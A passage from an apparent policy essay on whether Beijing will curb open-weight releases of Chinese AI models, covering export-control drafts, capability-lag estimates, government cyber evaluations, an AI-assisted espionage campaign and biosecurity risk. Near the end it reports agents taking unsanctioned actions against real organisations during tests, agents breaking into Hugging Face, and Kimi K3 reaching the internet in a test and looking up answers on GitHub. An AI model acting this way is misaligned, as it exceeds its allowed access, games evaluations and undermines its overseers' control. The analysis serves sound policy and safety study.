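Review could also burden small companies most. The Straits Times notes that Chinese AI firms already face strict content controls, a licensing regime and possible American sanctions, and expects the draft to add to the uncertainty. A filing tier would spare small firms that build small models, but Moonshot, a startup, has published the country's largest model. Moonshot needs releases for reputation and customers more than Tencent does, and Tencent has two well-known in-house security laboratories. A state-funded evaluator with a fixed deadline would narrow the gap, as would early testing. MiniMax has registered upcoming models as well as released ones, and a reviewer could likewise start on a nearly finished version and recheck only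 what changed.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated, as MOFCOM's 2-trillion-parameter line probably would within one or two model generations. A moving comparison avoids this but can drift, as DeepSeek's might. The two can be combined, with a moving comparison to select models for review and a fixed description of harm to decide the outcome. The models in the top ten can change every month without causing much trouble if a top-ten ranking only triggers a review. Whether a model is judged to give a novice serious help with a pathogen shouldn't depend on how many other models do the same, although a developer can fairly argue that one more such model adds little risk once several are public.

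### Review as a political veto

Officials could use a safety licence for other purposes, and the licence's design can't fully prevent that. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how the export catalogue has become "a toolbox of weaponizable dependencies". Recent additions have mostly been technologies for processing rare earths and making magnets and batteries, where China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the October draft targets industries where China holds a growing edge. If officials treat models as leverage, they could delay a release during a trade dispute however well the model did in its tests.

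The legal basis of the controls makes this more plausible. Akin notes that the catalogue rests on China's foreign trade law and technology trade regulations, which are separate from its regime for dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The officials in charge specialise in trade. Some also raised a harsher option at the July meetings with AI companies, according to Cheung and Wang, which was to treat leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. That idea concerned unauthorised transfers, not planned releases, but a manager deciding whether to upload a borderline model would probably notice it.

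Supporters of licensing can answer that Beijing already has a veto, since it can telephone Moonshot today and stop a release without giving a reason. Under a written procedure, the company would at least know which office decides and on what grounds. If silence past a deadline counted as approval, officials would also find it harder to block a model by doing nothing. Colville asks whether automatic licences will be "little more than extra paperwork" or a new means of control, and features like these would largely settle that question. MOFCOM hasn't proposed them so far.

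The answer is only partly convincing, because an official who informally vetoes a release may have to explain to superiors why a celebrated company didn't publish. Under a licensing system, the same official can simply not sign. Independent testing would make refusal somewhat harder to justify, since rejecting a model that had passed would look political, at least to people who saw the result. Companies that want to keep publishing therefore have a reason to support outside testing, even though their models might fail.

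## The case that permission will narrow as Chinese models catch up

Some observers think China has allowed open releases of its best models because openness helps a country that is behind. They expect Beijing to stop allowing this for its strongest models once Chinese developers lead, or once officials believe they do. The more careful versions of the argument predict only that the very best models will stay private, not that China will stop releasing open models.

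### What a leader would give away

ChinaTalk calls Chinese AI companies fast followers that gave up revenue to win trust by publishing their weights and architectures. A follower loses relatively little this way, because customers who insist on the best closed model will probably buy an American one anyway, and American laboratories can learn only so much from a model weaker than their own. A leader would lose far more, because it could have charged for a model nobody else sells, and its rivals would study the weights closely. If Chinese models caught up, the Z.ai engineer's reassurance that the United States already has stronger models would also stop being true.

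Officials might then treat a top model as a strategic asset. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that a country with a technological advantage can either guard it or spread it until the rest of the world depends on it, and that China "appears to be choosing the first path". He wrote on 14 July and relied on reports of that month's meetings. Kimi K3 had not yet been released, and MOFCOM did not promise an easy route for open source until three months later.

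Those reports do give him some support. The Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), says the aim was to protect national security and keep control of cutting-edge technology, and that worry about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had strengthened the effort. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, writes that China spent four decades learning from the world and now has to decide how much of its own knowledge to share.

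Beijing has already stopped a foreign company from acquiring an AI startup. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk, the Ministry of Commerce reviewed the deal, and a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission then forced its reversal. But that dispute was about ownership, which an open-weight release doesn't transfer.

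MOFCOM makes a similar distinction in the biotech part of its October draft. According to National Law Review, a company couldn't transfer ownership of a proprietary platform for cell and gene therapies abroad, but could license it to foreigners if ownership stayed in China. An official who cares mainly about ownership might therefore tolerate open weights, but one who wants to keep know-how from competitors wouldn't, because anyone who downloads the weights has most of what they need to use and study the model.

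### Control when leaders feel strong

In *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era*, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan offer a historical reason to expect tightening. They argue that Chinese leaders loosen their grip on technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. The economy matters too, because a growing one can absorb the damage that heavy regulation does. They divide AI policy since 2017 into four eras:

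| Era | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules for algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules for generative AI |
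| From early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Unsettled, with early signs of tightening |

During the crackdown, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba 2.8 billion dollars and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. Regulators were willing to wipe out tens of billions of dollars in value. Beijing also added algorithms to the export catalogue in 2020, which fits the pattern, although the TikTok dispute prompted it.

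The pattern reversed quickly once confidence fell. In April 2023 the CAC proposed generative AI rules that would have required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars published objections, and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied. By July the CAC had adopted a much milder version, the Interim Measures.

Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of another policy shift after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Provincial officials reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers, and some employees reportedly surrendered their passports. These restrictions would keep people and know-how in China, but DeepSeek continued to publish weights, including those of V4-Pro in 2026. Officials can apparently treat a company's staff as a national asset and still let the company release its models openly.

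The cycle is only moderate evidence for closure, because it has completed just two turns, in 2020 and 2022, and both had other causes, including the pandemic and the politics of the Party's centenary. Singer and Sheehan are also cautious about applying it to the present. They point out that technological confidence and economic growth moved in opposite directions in 2025 for the first time since 2017, so the old pattern gives no clear prediction. A weak economy is also a reason to keep models open, since a province can adapt a free model for a fraction of the cost of training one. According to The Strategist, Sheehan thinks the Party is unlikely to drop open source, because it brings too many political advantages.

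### What the forecasters expect

Most published forecasts stop well short of a ban. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, a column from the week after the October draft, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as Beijing showing that it can shut off the flow of models, without actually doing so. She thinks cutting off access would hurt foreign startups and research institutions even more than the Chinese industry.

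The Strategist forecasts a mix of open and closed models, with China less willing to share the weights of "a frontier AI model of unprecedented power". It compares Beijing's position to that of successive American governments, which have faced the problem of getting the world to adopt American technology without arming America's adversaries. ByteDance already releases some open models but keeps its flagship image and video generators closed.

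The Strategist gives no probability or date for its forecast, which makes it hard to score. The field is already mixed, since Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in the same month that Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. A sharper forecast would specify a level of capability and a deadline, such as whether, before the end of 2027, any Chinese company will publish the weights of a model that leads the world on a named index. It would also have to distinguish a company's commercial decision from an official order, which outsiders often can't do.

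In July, Transpacifica suggested watching for two signs of official limits: a closed flagship from a company that used to publish its best model, and an open model with government-required restrictions. Qwen4-Max looks like the first, though Alibaba had commercial reasons to keep it closed and had already kept Qwen3.7 closed months before the October draft. Moonshot's removal of hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training could be the second, but Moonshot may have chosen to do that itself.

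Predictions of closure warrant caution. Webster notes that observers have speculated about closure since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, and open-weight releases have continued.

### How to calculate a capability lag

Recent estimates put Chinese or open models about two to ten months behind the frontier. The basic way to measure this capability lag is to take a Chinese model's score on a test and find how much earlier an American model first scored as high.

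Suppose the best American model scores 140 points on 1 January, 150 on 1 April and 160 on 1 October. A Chinese model released on 1 October scores 149. The April model was the first American one to reach that level, so the lag is six months. If the Chinese model had scored 151, the October model would be the first American one to match it, and the lag would be zero.

A two-point gain in score shouldn't cut the estimated lag by six months, so an analyst might draw a straight line between the American scores. On that line the Americans passed 151 around April 18, which makes the lag 5.4 months. Another analyst might divide the nine-point gap between 151 and 160 by the average pace of American progress, 20 points in nine months, and get about four months, a third answer from the same data.

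The estimated gap depends as much on the choice of test as on the arithmetic. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models trail closed ones by roughly four to six months on tests whose questions are public, and by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. One likely reason is that developers can train towards a public test, sometimes without meaning to. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. The resulting scores are real, but GLM-5.3 is probably a narrower model than its American rivals, according to Interconnects.

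Two Chinese models show how much the answer can vary:

| Model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | First closed model with the same score on Artificial Analysis's index | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | First closed models to pass the same score thresholds | 5 months at higher thresholds, 8 to 9 at lower ones |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | US government evaluators | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | First closed model with the same score on Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 months |
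| GLM-5.2 | US government evaluators | About 6 months |

The index figures come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open releases. The threshold figures come from a reader's comment under *How far behind are open models*. V4-Pro is further behind at the lower thresholds because closed models had passed them months earlier, and no open model had passed them until V4-Pro passed several at once. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports the official estimates, which come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

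The average gap also depends on which models and years are counted. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also finds that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier edition of that comparison. The seven-month average includes the years when Chinese developers were furthest behind, and it counts closed Chinese models as well as open ones.

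### Was the gap widening in late 2026?

Chinese models looked very close to the frontier in the summer of 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. By November the gap looked much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* put the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65.

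Artificial Analysis changed its index between August and November, which can explain a small part of the gap's growth from three points to 18. GLM-5.2 scored 53 on the August version, ten points behind Opus 5. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* lists GLM-5.2 at 39 and Opus 5 at 51, a gap of 12 points, although neither model had changed. Anthropic's newer model probably explains more of the growth.

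Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The two models came out within weeks of each other, so the estimate must be a difference in capability converted into months, as in the example above.

The nine-month figure has weaker support. Tom's Hardware says the gap could grow to nine months if American curbs on chips and on copying from American models keep slowing Chinese developers. It shows no calculation and starts from a September Mozilla estimate of three to six months for open-weight models. Four to eight months is a reasonable summary of the better evidence for general capability in late 2026, and the gap was probably growing.

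But officials may not go by such numbers. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, points out that evaluations have consistently put China months behind, yet many Americans still believe it is catching up or winning. Chinese leaders can make the same mistake. In 2020 and 2021, many in the Party thought China had largely caught up because of its success in facial recognition and computer vision, and then the release of ChatGPT showed that it hadn't. If leaders tighten control when they feel strong, they could tighten it long before Chinese models reach parity.

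### What the releases of 2026 show

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 19 days after MOFCOM published its draft. A government that had decided to keep its best models closed would have been very unlikely to allow the release of the largest one then. But supporters of the follower theory can explain the release fairly easily, because the theory allows followers to publish and K3.1 Pro, though the best Chinese model, was well behind the best American ones.

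Kimi K3 fits this argument less well. Within a day of its unveiling in July, it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to The Wire China (2026). MOFCOM had already discussed limits with companies by then, and officials had eleven days before Moonshot published the weights, but they let the release go ahead. Leading one coding leaderboard doesn't show general parity, but K3 ranked third in the world overall, so if officials have a capability limit in mind near the frontier, it seems to be above K3's level.

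The timing of the October draft doesn't fit the theory neatly either. Officials began preparing it in the first half of 2026, before K3, when American evaluators put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind American models. The officials may have been motivated more by alarm at what American models could do than by pride in Chinese ones.

If the theory is right, China is more likely to keep permitting open-weight releases as its models fall further behind. Officials would have less to protect and more need of the customers and reputation that openness brings. MOFCOM's ranking test would also cover fewer Chinese models. If the lag does widen, continued releases through 2027 would be weak evidence against the theory, because it predicts them too. The two views make different predictions only if Chinese models catch up.

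Rising absolute capability could lead to restrictions even if China never catches up. With a constant lag of seven months, the best Chinese model of July 2027 would match the best American model of December 2026, and later models would be stronger still. A government worried about status has little reason to restrict releases while its developers trail. But if it worries about what foreigners could do with the weights, the lag offers only temporary reassurance, because even a follower's models will eventually be able to do what it fears. Which of these worries drives policy therefore matters more than the exact size of the lag.

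### What Beijing might do at parity

Parity would raise the value of keeping a model private, but also of publishing it. In The American Conservative, Jamison warns Washington that export restrictions push foreign customers towards other suppliers, who tend to keep them, and that AI systems improve as more people use them. His advice is for the United States, but it would apply just as well to China if it took the lead.

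The closest precedent for a government in that position is the American order of June 2026 that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department issued it in an unpublished letter, with no public rule. Beijing could act just as informally, but it would have to do so before the weights were uploaded, whereas American officials could act days after release because the models were closed.

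A delay seems more likely than a permanent ban. Beijing could let a company sell access to its best model but withhold the weights until a foreign model matched it. While Chinese and foreign models are close in capability, the wait would be short. If a Chinese model took the lead in January and an American one caught up in April, the weights would come out three months late. Officials would protect the model while it was unique, and the company would keep most of its reputation for openness. The delay would become serious only if China pulled far ahead, or if officials feared the capability itself, regardless of who else had it.

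### How a ban might end

The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in stages. Two weeks after the first letter, it allowed access for "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mondaq reported later that month that only approved American institutions could use Mythos. China could copy the first stage by giving weights to vetted recipients under contract, but it could not limit a public download to chosen users.

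China's own export controls are a similarly limited precedent for open-weight releases. MOFCOM proposes automatic approval for exports of technology used to discover new gene-therapy targets if they serve purposes such as humanitarian relief, a public-health emergency or joint research abroad, according to National Law Review. Technology for making pathogens more dangerous would stay prohibited, without these exceptions. In the same week as the AI draft, MOFCOM also proposed streamlining exports of some dual-use goods for civil aviation, according to Akin. The ministry does ease controls, sometimes while adding others, but it does so for a known use or industry. A developer that publishes weights can't promise that they will be used only for a particular purpose or in a particular industry.

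A ban on open weights would therefore have to end model by model. The easiest to release would be old models that others had overtaken. MOFCOM says it will remove outdated technologies from the export catalogue, and a model from eighteen months earlier would be a natural candidate. Officials could also allow a model's release once a foreign company had published an equally capable one, since withholding it would then protect nothing. That is already plausible for small models. Tom's Hardware gives the American Inkling 2 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B the same score of 20 points.

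Beijing would probably let developers publish current frontier models again only after a larger change. In Singer and Sheehan's account, the crackdown that began in 2020 eased only after ChatGPT had shaken China's confidence, at a time of very weak growth and public protests. By analogy, Beijing might lift a ban on open releases if Chinese developers fell clearly behind or lost their foreign users because of it. If neither happened, a ban imposed once Chinese models had caught up could last for years.

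Developers would most likely need a permit and have to pass a set of tests before releasing weights, and officials might apply these requirements more lightly with practice. The CAC's filing system for generative AI services is a mildly encouraging comparison. Singer and Sheehan report that companies filed 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, as regulators grew more confident that they could control what the models produced. The comparison is imperfect because the CAC can suspend a chatbot after approving it but can't recall released weights.

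## How dangerous a model would have to be

If Beijing worries mainly about what other people could do with the weights, its policy depends on how much danger officials will accept. Webster expects them to curb open releases only when security risks that they can't mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. That would be a fairly high threshold for a ban. Officials could allow the release of a dangerous model because its developer had found a way to reduce the danger without withholding the weights, or because most of the harm would fall on other countries.

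Others seem to have expected a lower threshold for restricting open releases. According to Cheung and Wang, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote on 17 July that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of a model as capable as Kimi K3. Huang Li's negative list, read literally, would have barred that release.

The releases of 2026 give a rough minimum for how dangerous a model would have to be before China blocked its open-weight release. Moonshot published K3 in July and the more capable K3.1 Pro in November, so officials apparently still found K3.1 Pro acceptable in early November. This assumes they knew what the model could do, and no Chinese rule required anyone to test it and tell them. Officials can also lower the threshold at any time.

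Webster cautions that asking why Beijing hasn't stopped open releases assumes there was good reason to expect that it would. He compares the question to one American scholars kept asking, why China hadn't become a democracy as it grew richer. Still, he considers four developments that might change officials' minds: political dissent, cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and American accidents that serve as a warning.

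### Political dissent

Webster thinks dissent is an unlikely trigger, mainly because officials could trace the organisers. He adds that developers train political limits into the weights, and that discontent large enough to overwhelm the state's targeted repression would threaten the Party with or without AI.

His point about political limits is the weakest, because anyone who has the weights can remove the limits with further training. But the rest of his argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves. A dissident with an uncensored model can write better political material but still has to distribute it on platforms that the state watches.

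### Cyberattacks on Chinese interests

Webster finds it "entirely possible" that cyber risk will lead Beijing to tighten control. His example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found vulnerabilities unnoticed for years, including some in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic at first gave it only to organisations it trusted, so they could strengthen their defences. If a Chinese company published an equally capable model, criminals and hostile governments could use it to attack Chinese systems. A disaster traced to a Chinese model would also hurt the country's reputation, and Webster recalls the recriminations over Covid.

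Webster also gives reasons why the bar may be higher than this suggests. China was already very vulnerable to sabotage and espionage by states such as the US, so in his view a stronger model changes the kind of vulnerability more than the amount. The US government can get Mythos if it wants it, regardless of what Moonshot publishes. And Chinese defenders are surely using the tools they have to protect the most critical systems. He finds it hard to name a capability that would change how vulnerable officials feel.

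This part of his argument applies better to American spies than to criminals. Ransomware gangs don't have Mythos, and a government that has come to accept foreign espionage may not accept gangs shutting down its hospitals.

### What government testers found

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have published most of the independent evidence on how well Chinese models can hack. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. The hacking benchmark has 285 difficult puzzles from a university training site. V4-Pro solved about 32% of them, which CAISI estimated from a sample, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

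CAISI combines results with a method from exam scoring called item response theory. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

CAISI then converts capability to a points scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 12 times better. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4-Pro should solve it about 7% of the time. The scores cover all five fields and are the basis for CAISI's estimate that V4-Pro was eight months behind.

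UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers only hacking. In July the institute reported testing V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, which puts it four months behind. V4-Pro was five months behind.

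The institute also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was released. UK AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

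The testers didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. They also treat the network test as weaker evidence than the short tasks, partly because a model may get stuck on it more from poor planning than from poor hacking.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. They first published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights, and updated it in August. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each.

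K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, whereas the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, and the two best American models did so in six and seven.

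The institutes conclude from that one success that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. That is a real capability, although the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately built in a route for attackers. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on.

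The gap between K3 and the American models was large, but officials in Beijing could also see that K3 had some ability to attack a network unaided and little to restrain it, and they still allowed its release.

### When an open model would match Mythos Preview

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and recorded some of the largest capability jumps it had ever seen. If open models trail frontier models by four to seven months, one of them should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, put the lag at five to seven months in June, which would narrow the window to September through November.

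Chinese companies published several flagship models during or just before that window:

| Model | Weights published | Evidence on its hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | UK and US government tests: well below the strongest American models |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Found software vulnerabilities, which Z.ai at first listed publicly |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | Moonshot's own test: better than K3 |
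| Hy4 | 20 November | Tencent's own audit: no obvious offensive capability |

This evidence doesn't settle whether an open model had caught up with Mythos Preview. The two institutes compared K3 with the strongest American models of July, some of them newer than Mythos Preview, so the gap they found doesn't show how far K3 was from the April model. K3 may have been closer to it than the headline result implies. GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of UK AISI's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and Mythos Preview was apparently the first. If that simulation was The Last Ones, no model had completed it before April, and K3 did so about three months later, in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, however, K3 looks much further behind.

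K3.1 Pro is the best candidate to match Mythos Preview, but no government tester seems to have published an evaluation of it by early December. The Indian Express reports that it scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test. An otherwise similar version, trained without the company's measures to reduce cyber risk, scored 90.5%. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified either score, and without a Mythos Preview score on the same test, they can't show whether K3.1 Pro matches it.

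The arithmetic also assumes that open models will keep improving at the pace of the American ones, including any sudden jumps. UK AISI, which measured the lag against models released up to February, warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that came in April. If open models improved steadily but still fell just short of Mythos Preview in November, they would at best match a model from March, so they would lag by at least eight months.

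A second difficulty is that companies now make some models worse at hacking before they publish them. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg found that Moonshot and Tencent had both done so by November. The published models may therefore fall further behind the American ones while the companies' internal versions keep up. Beijing could see both versions if it asked, but foreign testers see only the published ones.

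Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5, by June 2026. With the same lag, an open model would match it between October 2026 and January 2027.

### Skill, money and motive

Even if a model were confirmed to match Mythos Preview, China might still permit its open-weight release, since, as Webster points out, an attacker also needs skill, resources and a motive. Anthropic searched for flaws with a skilled security team and a great deal of computing power, and most attackers have neither.

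Suppose 100 groups want to attack Chinese networks, but 60 of them lack the skill to use a model well. Of the other 40, 30 already get what they want from models that anyone can download. A stronger release would then add at most ten capable attackers, and fewer if some can't afford to run it. But a better model may reduce the skill an attacker needs. If a third of the unskilled groups could use it, the release would add up to 30 attackers instead of ten.

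The best recent evidence comes from attacks on other countries. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how a China-linked spying group used AI agents against foreign ministries, American chip and defence firms and other targets. The group connected ARTEX, a freely available attack tool, to a DeepSeek model and to a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. In the 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries.

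Accounts of the damage differ. The headline of Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) puts the number of compromised targets at 140. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed attackers were active at nine organisations after breaking in. Nine is the safer figure for successful intrusions, though it counts only those that CrowdStrike could confirm.

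A person chose the targets and stepped in at decision points, and the methods were familiar, so the model mostly added speed and reach. CrowdStrike expects such tools to let small teams attack many targets at once, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* quotes a Google researcher who called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers, and says extortion gangs have used ARTEX too. This somewhat weakens Webster's point about skill, because the tool supplies part of the expertise. Neither the tool's author nor DeepSeek can take back the copies.

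Money was hardly an obstacle. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices CAISI listed for DeepSeek V4-Pro in May, this input would cost about 2,400 dollars if none of it repeated earlier text, and about 20 dollars if DeepSeek could reuse all of it from memory. The group may have used a different DeepSeek model, and output costs extra, but a criminal gang could pay sums like these. One full run of UK AISI's network test cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated 1.19 dollars with V4-Pro. But searching widely used software for unknown flaws, as Anthropic's team did, takes far more computing.

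The CrowdStrike case, though, is weak evidence of what Beijing would decide. The victims were foreign and the attackers were linked to China, so Chinese officials had little reason to feel threatened, beyond some embarrassment. ARTEX also works with American models. If the group used DeepSeek's model through DeepSeek's servers, keeping the weights private would have made no difference. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro six days after CrowdStrike's report.

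### Whether Chinese defenders can patch first

A flaw is of little use to an attacker once everyone has fixed it. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally good model for free. This lag gives defenders four to seven months.

Chinese defenders get only part of this benefit. When an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in Chrome or OpenBSD, the fix reaches Chinese users as well. But Chinese banks and ministries can't get Mythos, and nobody with access is likely to be checking software that only China uses. Defenders of those systems can prepare only between the time a Chinese company has a strong model of its own and the time that company publishes the weights.

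A developer can give defenders more time to prepare before it releases a model's weights. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights, according to Ding and Anderson. A ministry that feared attacks on Chinese systems could ask every developer to do the same, and to give defenders two or three months with a new model before releasing its weights. Officials would then face what Webster would call a risk they can mitigate, and would have less reason for a ban.

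Patching has limits, however. In one of the October intrusions, the attackers used login keys from a 2022 file, and the victim had probably never changed those keys. Many organisations don't fix even the problems they know about, so a longer wait helps them very little.

### Biological and chemical misuse

Webster says the most closely watched risk outside hacking is that someone will use a model to help develop a pathogen or a chemical weapon. He thinks even a laboratory proof of concept could get leaders' attention and lead to new controls. But stopping open releases would be only one possible response. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Experts disagree about whether such measures are enough, and Webster says Chinese officials may decide they are enough for China.

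The public evidence on Chinese models is thin here. UK AISI says its open-weight results cover only hacking and don't support conclusions about other abilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 results were inconclusive and cover models that are now old. For frontier models in general, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds scores up to 60% above an expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions.

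In CAISI's evaluation, V4-Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On another science benchmark they scored 74% and 79%. The gap in hacking was far larger, with V4-Pro at 32% and GPT-5.5 at 71%. If biological misuse depended mostly on scientific knowledge, open models might be closer to the frontier in this field than in hacking. But it may well not, because growing and handling a pathogen takes practical skill that exam questions don't measure.

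Refusals offered little protection in the older models. NIST (2025), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, from May 2025, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The test covered malicious requests in general.

Some Chinese developers expect the danger to grow. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November that models' cyber ability, and "soon the bio ability", would become strong enough to cause real harm.

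A biological scare may prompt Beijing to act faster than a cyber one, although Webster doesn't make this argument. An infectious disease released abroad can reach China within days. Defenders can patch software in an afternoon, but a vaccine takes months to develop and then has to reach more than a billion people. After Covid, officials also have a better idea of the political damage an epidemic can do.

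### A warning from American accidents

Webster's last trigger is an accident in the United States. Chinese experts have told him that the Americans will probably be the first to encounter any extraordinary danger from advanced models, since their models are about six months ahead. Officials in Beijing may therefore believe they can wait, because after a serious American accident they would still have time to block a Chinese model that could cause the same harm.

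An American accident could also make Chinese officials more confident about open releases if American companies found a fix, because Beijing could require the same fix and let publication continue. Webster cites Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks a major incident could well lead China to stop the most advanced open releases, but Webster notes that this needn't mean stopping all of them. Waiting for an American accident is risky, though. An American company can switch off a closed model when it misbehaves, but by then China may already have published the weights of a model with the same fault, and it couldn't recall them.

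Several incidents involving American models served as warnings in 2026. In one, UK AISI gave agents a hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model with its misuse filters off. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

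In August a Chinese model was involved in a milder incident. The American startup Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3 on security exercises when the model found that it could reach the internet. It looked up the answers on the software-sharing site GitHub but didn't attack anyone. Frontier hadn't meant to allow the connection, but the network settings did, according to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026).

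Frontier ran the test using free software from UK AISI that each user has to configure. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) made the episode sound more alarming by describing an escape from a British government testing environment. The institute called the startup's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible". Frontier's chief executive said the episode suggested that K3 lacks the internal guardrails of other models, but one badly sealed test is weak evidence for that, especially when American models had gone further and attacked real targets.

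The episode does show that an openly published model will take a shortcut that its users didn't intend. Chinese officials don't seem to have treated it as a warning. The news broke on 7 August, and Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max six days later.

### What would show that the limit had been reached

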